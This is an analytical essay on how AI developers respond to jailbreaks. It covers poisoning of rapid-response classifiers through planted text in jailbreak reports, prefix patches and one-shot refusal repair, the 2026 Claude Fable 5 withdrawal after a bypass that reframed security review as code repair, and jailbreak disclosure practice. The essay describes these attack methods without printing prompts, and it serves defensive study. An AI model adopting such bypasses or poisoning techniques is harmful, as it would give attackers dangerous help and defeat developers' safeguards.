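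The second kind of poisoning makes the classifier miss harmful requests. It learns to treat some unrelated topic as a sign that a request is safe, and an attacker who knows the topic can add it to a harmful request. In one of the most successful tests, the poisoned classifier missed 98% of plainly worded harmful requests that included the topic, though the target model's own training might still lead it to refuse them. Results for jailbreaks varied more. In one test, the poisoned classifier missed 55% of jailbreaks from a family it had just trained on, while a classifier trained on clean data missed none.

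An earlier abstract of *Rapid Poison* said that both kinds of poisoning flip nearly all the labels they target. The full paper calls the effect substantial, but near-complete only in some cases, which fits the results better.

Learning from very few reports could make the problem worse, because the method generates many training examples from each one. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a single real attack could lead to 1,000 generated examples in a training set of about 12,000. A planted report could therefore corrupt as much as 8% of the data if it misled the generating model every time, far more than the 1% that Huang and colleagues needed.

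Huang and colleagues tested two protections. The first was a separate language model that screened reported jailbreaks before the generating model read them. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, so an attacker would need to submit about 175 poisoned reports to get 18 through. For the type of planted text that was hardest to detect, the screen missed 24.1%, and about 75 reports would be enough. The second protection tried to cut out the planted text and keep the rest, but it often deleted the whole report or left traces of the planted text behind. Discarding any suspicious report would be simpler, since the method needs so few.

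The second protection replaced the generating model with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. In the professional-law test, false positives fell from 98% to 0%, but this result comes from only one subject and one fixed way of writing the planted text. Huang and colleagues cited other research in which attackers got past SecAlign by adapting their methods, and they expected the same to happen here.

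They also suggested that a specialised model that resists injection would probably write worse imitations than a leading general one. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this loss of quality would be tolerable, because even switching from their weakest generator to their strongest changed the success rate by only about 40%. I would accept somewhat worse imitations for a generator that is much harder to hijack.

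The experiments by Huang and colleagues show that a developer shouldn't feed attackers' text into an automatic training process without checking it. When there are only a handful of reports, a person can read every one, along with a sample of what the generating model produced. Huang and colleagues also conclude that a rapid-response system can't combine fast adaptation, good performance on harmless requests and resistance to manipulated data. Their experiments don't establish this, and the SecAlign result is evidence against it. Before publishing, the researchers told the developers they thought might be affected, and they received approval to release the work.

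### Patching the model itself

Retraining a classifier does not change the model behind it. Two other methods alter the model's behaviour directly, and both are intended as small, quick changes.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) add a learned prefix to every input to the model. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. The prefix consists of 50 such lists, which training adjusts directly and which don't have to correspond to real words. It steers the model much as a written instruction would, without changing the model's weights.

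Training a prefix requires a safer model to imitate. In the first stage, software adjusts the prefix *P* to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(safer model's answer | *P*, request)

The sum runs over the training requests, and the loss falls as the patched model becomes more likely to give the safer model's answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same request to train the prefix to favour the safer model's answer over the original model's. The first stage alone produced fluent text but improved safety only slightly, while the second alone made the answers safer but damaged the writing.

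The researchers tested prefixes on three problems, using open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For toxic language, they used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23, and measured the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in 25 tries. The prefix reduced this share from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama 2 and from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama 3. For gender bias, they used 144 prompts about professions with Llama 2 and two versions of Vicuna. For harmful requests, they used 320 prompts with Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. On gender bias and harmful requests, the patched models came close to the safer models they had imitated.

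The patch's main attraction is its small size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model, and adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. A supplier could send it to customers who run their own copies of the model, which a change to a hosted classifier wouldn't affect. But customers have to choose to install it, and someone who wants harmful answers can leave the prefix out.

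Arif and colleagues' claim that the patches preserve fluency seems overstated for Llama 3. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, rose from 8.0 to 14.4, while the safer model it imitated scored only 9.5. Combining patches was difficult. In a separate test on Llama 2, 43% of prompts drew a toxic answer when only a toxicity patch was used. Adding a separately trained patch for gender bias raised the figure to 83%, and averaging the two patches brought it back to 100%. The best approach was to continue training the first patch on both problems, which gave 58%. Software companies can usually release new fixes without undoing earlier ones, but these patches don't yet allow that reliably.

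The other method repairs a damaged model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. A customer can use this to remove the model's refusals, and ordinary training data sometimes weakens them by accident. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that they could restore the refusals by training the damaged model ten times on one more example, a general question about bypassing security checks paired with a refusal.

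An algorithm chose that example from 256 candidates. It searched for one that would bring the model's answers to harmful questions back towards the original model's without changing its answers on the customer's own task. The choice of example affected how well the repair worked. A damaged Llama 2 answered none of the harmful test questions after being repaired with a general refusal, but still answered 16.4% of them when the example was a refusal about malware.

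They tested the repair on Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4.1. The figures below show the percentage of harmful requests answered by each of three models that they had damaged with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | After damage | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

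The researchers gave GPT-4.1 an easier test. In the main comparison, they had fine-tuned it on a harmless database task, and it then answered 12.4% of harmful requests. The repair reduced this to zero, but it used ten examples because OpenAI's system required at least ten. In that comparison, the repair took about a minute of computing time, and both GPT-4.1 and Llama 2 kept nearly all of their skill at the database task.

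Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at how training changes the weights. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and different refusals pushed them in much the same few directions. The researchers scored the overlap between the main directions for one general refusal and those for the whole set of 256, where 1 would be a complete match. The scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the model and the example. One well-chosen refusal can therefore have much of the same effect as hundreds. Adding more safety examples brought little further benefit and made the models worse at the customer's task.

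The repair restores roughly the level of safety that the model had before, which for Mistral wasn't very high. The main tests used ordinary harmful requests, so they don't show that the repair defends against jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also list no measure of how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, and repeatedly training a model on a refusal could plausibly make it do so more. Still, the repair is cheap enough that a company offering fine-tuning on its own servers can run it after every customer's job, without first working out which customers meant harm. A customer who can download the model can undo the repair with another round of harmful training.

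## Withdrawing and patching a released model: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

While a developer builds a patch, it can leave the model running or take it offline. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for about 18 days, against its own judgement, because of a bypass it considered minor. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

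### The safeguards at launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme that gives defenders of important software early access to models with unusual hacking skills. Claude Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards and was open to everyone.

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. This fallback made false positives less disruptive, since the user got a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average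 over all users, and biologists would have encountered fallback far more often, because most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

One of Fable 5's safeguards at first altered the model's answers to some questions about AI research without notifying the user, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised Anthropic for hiding this. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with a classifier like the others.

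Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some probably harmless requests and allow only those that looked very clearly safe. It calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. After the model's return, Anthropic published the categories behind the cybersecurity classifiers. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

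| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
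| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

If a filter has a wide safety margin, meaning that it also blocks some harmless requests, a successful bypass may only unblock work that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. A wider margin gives people more of these harmless bypasses to find, so a strict filter could lead to more jailbreak reports than a lax one.

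With these models, Anthropic began retaining data for 30 days, including requests made through other companies' clouds. It wanted to use the data to study jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that they couldn't opt out and that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data.

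Before launch, paid outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner tried 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

### The first jailbreak claim

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it).

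Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method was not a jailbreak of its safety systems (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The method got the model to continue after a refusal, a long-known weakness of language models, but did not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

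Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Trained refusals are a safeguard, so a prompt that defeats them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, if the outputs came from Fable 5. Anthropic used the word only for techniques that also defeat the classifiers and give meaningful help with serious harm. The distinction matters in practice because, in Anthropic's 2025 tests on an earlier model, classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past refusals. Still, outsiders had to trust Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced, and wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

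### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also tested Fable 5 after the launch by giving it code with known flaws. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as routine repair. The model had to find the flaws to repair them, and an attacker could use the same information. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had identified several flaws and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

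Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

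Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Herrera and Nolan say the administration demanded either a fix or a withdrawal. A fix was hardly possible in 90 minutes, since even the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its safeguards only once a day.

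At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

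Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available. A developer that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving US citizens, although few online services collect that information.

The shutdown also cut off the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. One business customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes.

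### The return and the patch

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use it, along with their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the controls.

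This order makes sense because of who could use each model. Mythos 5's users didn't need a jailbreak to reach its hacking abilities, but there were few of them, and the government could approve each organisation by name. Anyone could use Fable 5, so the government had to depend on the filters.

Anthropic therefore worked with the government on a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as before. The new classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies it.

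Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, had predicted something like this. She wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been half right. Anthropic did block the technique, but an attacker using it sends much the same request as a programmer repairing faulty code, and Anthropic lists repairing simple flaws as a benign use. A filter that catches attackers is therefore bound to block some legitimate repair requests.

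The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic published no result for modified versions of it. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, modified attacks were harder to block than the originals.

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration exploit. If so, someone whose request is blocked may still get much the same help. The patch reduces the danger only to the extent that the technique could have made Fable 5 do things Opus 4.8 can't.

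The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that its review came before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both sets of safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic benefits from this endorsement, and its announcement doesn't describe the researchers' methods or give measurements. The praise for the old safeguards is still notable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions.

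Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. The cloud versions followed soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints are consistent with the new classifier, but the biology restrictions probably weren't new, since Anthropic had sent most such questions to Opus 4.8 from the start.

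### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic objected to the shutdown, arguing that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

The first argument is strong, because a rule strict enough to remove Fable 5 would have removed its competitors too. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the government acted, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though testers had kept finding universal jailbreaks for it.

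Anthropic ran Amazon's examples on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried reproduced the one demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless in themselves.

The evidence about the technique is weaker because Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws, while Fable 5 is most dangerous when it can find flaws that other models miss. If the same approach had worked on harder code, it could have unblocked an ability that Anthropic classes as high-risk. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability, but its announcement doesn't describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, though Anthropic said on 12 June that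 they had given it only verbal evidence.

The demonstration exploit is also awkward for Anthropic. The company's first statement said that everything disclosed to it was benign or minor, and described the technique as asking the model to fix flaws in a codebase. Its 30 June account included the exploit. Anthropic's categories place writing exploits under high-risk dual use, yet it classed the bypass as minor and within the safety margin. That classification is defensible given that Haiku can write the same exploit, but it judges severity by what other models can do rather than by the kind of task.

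About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponising them, but "not uniquely good". This assessment helped Anthropic's case but contradicted its marketing, which described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world.

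No body independent of both sides decided how serious the bypass was. Amazon, which found it, had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and Kahn cites an Axios report that this choice may have inflamed the dispute because an official regarded her as a "radical Democrat". CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, head of that department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal responded that the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone.

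Anthropic agreed that governments had no common standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a reporting programme on HackerOne.

### The government's reasons and conditions

Kessler denied that Jassy's call was the basis for the order, saying the government had acted on its "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The letter relied partly on a rule against technology reaching foreign military-intelligence services. One official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a threat because they didn't reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

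Distrust had also been growing for weeks. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted, and a patch alone might not have satisfied them.

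The conditions for lifting the controls support this reading. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks proactively, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, from Fox Business, quotes a post in which Lutnick also referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

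Anthropic's own account contains four broader promises:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
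- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all developers of leading models.

None of these published commitments sets a level of jailbreak resistance that a model must reach. During the talks, officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. They got a block on one technique and a closer view of Anthropic's future work. That may well be more useful than an impossible guarantee, but other developers still don't know which jailbreak would get their models withdrawn. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that a government that intervenes should at least follow a predictable process. Kessler seemed comfortable with the uncertainty. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary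 route.

### How long each step took

The public record allows a rough division of the exposure window and the recovery that followed.

| Step | When | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bypass | After the launch on 9 June, by 11 June | About two days at most |
| Deciding to withdraw | From Jassy's call on 11 June to the letter on 12 June | About a day |
| Taking the model offline | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. to about 10 p.m. | Under five hours |
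| Building and testing the patch | 12 to 30 June | 18 days at most |
| Restoring access | 1 July on Anthropic's platforms, later on clouds | One day or more |

The public could use the bypass for less than four days because the model was withdrawn long before the patch was ready. Anthropic objected to the order, so it would probably have left the model running while it worked on any fix. The bypass would then have remained usable until the new classifier reached every cloud. With the model offline, delays in the cloud rollout kept customers waiting for access but did not expose anyone to the old weakness.

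It is unknown how long the patch took to build. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, and the 18 days include that period, the government's testing and the negotiation of terms. Anthropic may have had a working classifier well before the end of the month.

The quick discovery owed a lot to luck. Amazon's researchers were looking for weaknesses and reported what they found, but an attacker could have found the same approach on the first day and kept it secret. Keeping data for 30 days would let Anthropic search for earlier uses of the approach, but the company did not mention such a search in its announcement.

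### Loosening the filters again

The withdrawal ended on 1 July, but the false positives continued. Anthropic addressed those in biology first. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, it explained that it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months.

The revision used the method behind Constitutional Classifiers. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. After retraining the classifier, they checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and clinicians should get more help.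 Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less.

About 15 of every 100 biology requests that previously fell back would still do so. This figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people, but not its accuracy, because some of the original 100 may have deserved blocking. Anthropic published no figure for how many harmful requests the narrower filter misses.

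The revision that loosened the biology filter came 59 days after launch, while tightening the cyber filter took 18 days at most. Political pressure explains some of the difference, but loosening a filter is also harder than tightening one. A developer can block one more technique by accepting more false positives, but to let harmless requests through, the classifier has to distinguish them from dangerous ones that may look almost identical.

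Anthropic kept the cautious approach for Fable 5.1, released in September. It gave the model a wider cyber safety margin because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A wider margin is compatible with fewer false positives because Anthropic counts only blocks of uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. The comparison may therefore leave out deliberate blocks of borderline requests. It also uses Fable 5 as it was before the July patch, so the improvement over the patched version could be larger.

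Anthropic also made a concession on data retention. Businesses had complained that the 30-day rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that a new system will eventually give them the privacy of zero data retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still lists a 30-day requirement for models such as Fable 5.1, except for organisations the company has expressly authorised. If Anthropic keeps no record of a customer's conversations, its staff can't check who used a jailbreak before anyone reported it.

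## Reporting a jailbreak and rating its severity

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, their company could tell Anthropic directly. Someone without contacts at the developer may not know where to report a jailbreak, and may never learn whether the developer fixed it.

### One jailbreak, several developers

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was working at MATS, a nonprofit for AI safety research, on software that monitors AI agents for signs of deception. To train it, he had written a prompt that made a language model produce realistic fictional records of agents misbehaving. He had been planning to release the code that contained the prompt. On 9 September, he began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt, and within two or three hours he had turned it into a universal jailbreak for one model. About three days later, he had confirmed that the jailbreak worked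 unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried. It combined techniques that other people had already published, and a user only had to insert a question.

He began reporting the jailbreak that month and tried to reach every developer whose models it affected. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction. Both companies required researchers to be accepted into a bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws, and to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

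xAI did give a separate email address for problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got an automated reply and nothing else. At other companies, he and Gleave found that they needed personal contacts to get a report to the right team.

They conclude that a researcher outside the bounty schemes has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. This seems slightly too strong for Anthropic, which excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty but provides an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Providing an address does not commit Anthropic to replying, however. According to Barton-Cooper, some developers fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new models without addressing it.

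### Testing the jailbreak on 23 models

Barton-Cooper later ran the jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, none of them OpenAI. He took 179 harmful requests from *ClearHarm*, a public test set. FAR.AI, which made the set, had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write requests that no model should answer about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Another Claude model graded each answer from 0 to 1, and Barton-Cooper counted only scores of 1 as successes.

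He tested most models twice, once with reasoning (the working-out a model does before it answers) switched off or at its lowest setting, and once with it set high. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at the low setting.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 99.4% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0.6% |
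| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast: 17.3% | Grok 4.5: 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 98.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99.4% |

Five of the six developers improved, some of them greatly. The overall figures don't show some large differences between topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyber attacks but only 35 of the other 150. Models usually answered fewer requests when they reasoned more. Kimi K2.5's rate fell from 99.4% to 23.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 91.6% to 98.9%. Answers with a perfect score could still be wrong. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok and found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong but gave extensive practical detail on high-risk topics.

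Each row of the table compares two different models, so a jailbreak that fails on the later one doesn't show that the developer acted on the report. Between the two models, the developer could have changed the training, the filters and the way the model reasons. Any of those changes could have stopped the jailbreak even if nobody at the company had read Barton-Cooper's email. Developers also had other warnings, because the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator had independently published something similar.

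The results for Grok 4 come closest to a before-and-after test of a single model. It was among the easiest to jailbreak when Barton-Cooper first tried it in autumn 2025, but in the later test it fully answered only 11.2% of the requests. xAI therefore probably changed the safeguards on a model it had released, despite its silence. In the visible summaries of the newer behaviour, Grok models often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before refusing. A flag for a whole subject looks more like general hardening than a patch for one technique, but xAI has not confirmed either.

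Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when Barton-Cooper asked them plainly, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public. It answered none of them inside the jailbreak, so something in Anthropic's system was apparently reacting to the jailbreak as well as the request. A patch for this jailbreak could explain that, but so could a classifier trained on hundreds of other attacks.

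Telling a narrow patch from general hardening would take a different experiment, one that tests the same model shortly before and after a suspected fix with the original jailbreak, reworded versions of it, and unrelated jailbreaks of similar strength. The developer made a narrow patch if only the original stopped working, and hardened the system in general if the unrelated jailbreaks got weaker too. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a hosted model, because they don't know when the filters change and can't go back to the earlier version.

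### Why ordinary software flaws close faster

Some fixes are much easier to date. In 2025, CAISI, the US government testing body, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In 2026, OpenAI patched a bypass of Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts contact with outside systems to make users' data harder to steal.

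With an ordinary software flaw, a program usually does something its designers can identify as wrong, such as accepting a command without checking who sent it. Engineers can find and fix the faulty code, then write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Few legitimate users depend on the faulty behaviour, so the repair causes them little disruption.

A jailbreak can rarely be traced to a faulty line of code. The model is following instructions, as it was trained to do, when it should have refused. The developer has to retrain the model or a classifier, then check that the change hasn't blocked harmless requests. A repaired permission check stops everyone without permission, but a jailbreak fix can be partial. The best patch in the Rapid Response experiment still let through some variants of the attacks it had learned from.

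AI safeguards can have either of the two kinds of flaw. The programming error in Anthropic's 2025 prototype, for example, was an ordinary software flaw. An attack on an agent may also combine a software flaw with a prompt that hijacks the model, and a developer can sometimes stop the attack by fixing the software flaw.

The nature of the flaws probably does not fully explain OpenAI's speed. CAISI works with OpenAI, so its report would not have sat unread in a general inbox. The one-business-day figure covers only the repair, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from it how long the flaws had existed or whether anyone else had found them.

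### What researchers may say afterwards

When a report does reach the right people, the researcher may have to keep quiet about it permanently. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest guarded model and a set of harmful biology questions for the jailbreak to answer. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they took part. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", though Anthropic may publish what they submit.

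OpenAI's terms are similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them as covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed makes sense, because publishing it would give attackers a working method. Permanent secrecy is harder to defend, but a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work elsewhere, as Barton-Cooper's did, and attackers can develop variants from a published technique. He withheld his prompt for similar reasons and published the results with only a general description.

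But the danger to other developers' customers is also a reason to tell those developers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a problem affecting several AI services to report it separately to each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the bounty agreements don't clearly allow this for jailbreaks, so a researcher who signs with one company may be unsure whether he can warn another. The two propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is out or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers in the meantime. Prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. That seems right, since a general description helps an attacker much less than the prompt itself does.

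Developers also decide how serious each report is. Anthropic grades submissions to its bounty programme with an internal rubric and at its own discretion. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, and he has found that even these companies dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a motive to grade a successful attack as minor.

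Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from responding, because a written record that they knew about a risk could later help someone prove negligence. This part of their case is speculative. Ignoring a report does little to avoid such a record, since the researcher still has a copy of the email.

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content, which warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to explain how a user had obtained a harmful answer.

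Google is right that lasting resistance to jailbreaks takes years of work, but a quick patch can help in the meantime. The Rapid Response results suggest that one example of a jailbreak can be enough to start on a patch. Even if Google couldn't patch a serious jailbreak quickly, it would need to know about it to decide whether to restrict the model or search its logs for people using the jailbreak.

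After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a more open programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other developers about it, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, whereas researchers who find biological jailbreaks can be paid but barred from discussing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risks does. Secrecy is easier to justify for biology, because a software update cannot fix a population's vulnerability to a pathogen. But this is a stronger reason to hide the model's outputs than to hide the fact that a safeguard failed.

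### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper had to find a separate way to contact each company. He and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would take reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Everyone would keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while developers worked on fixes. The researcher could then publish with credit and receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how long each fix took, information missing from Barton-Cooper's own evidence.

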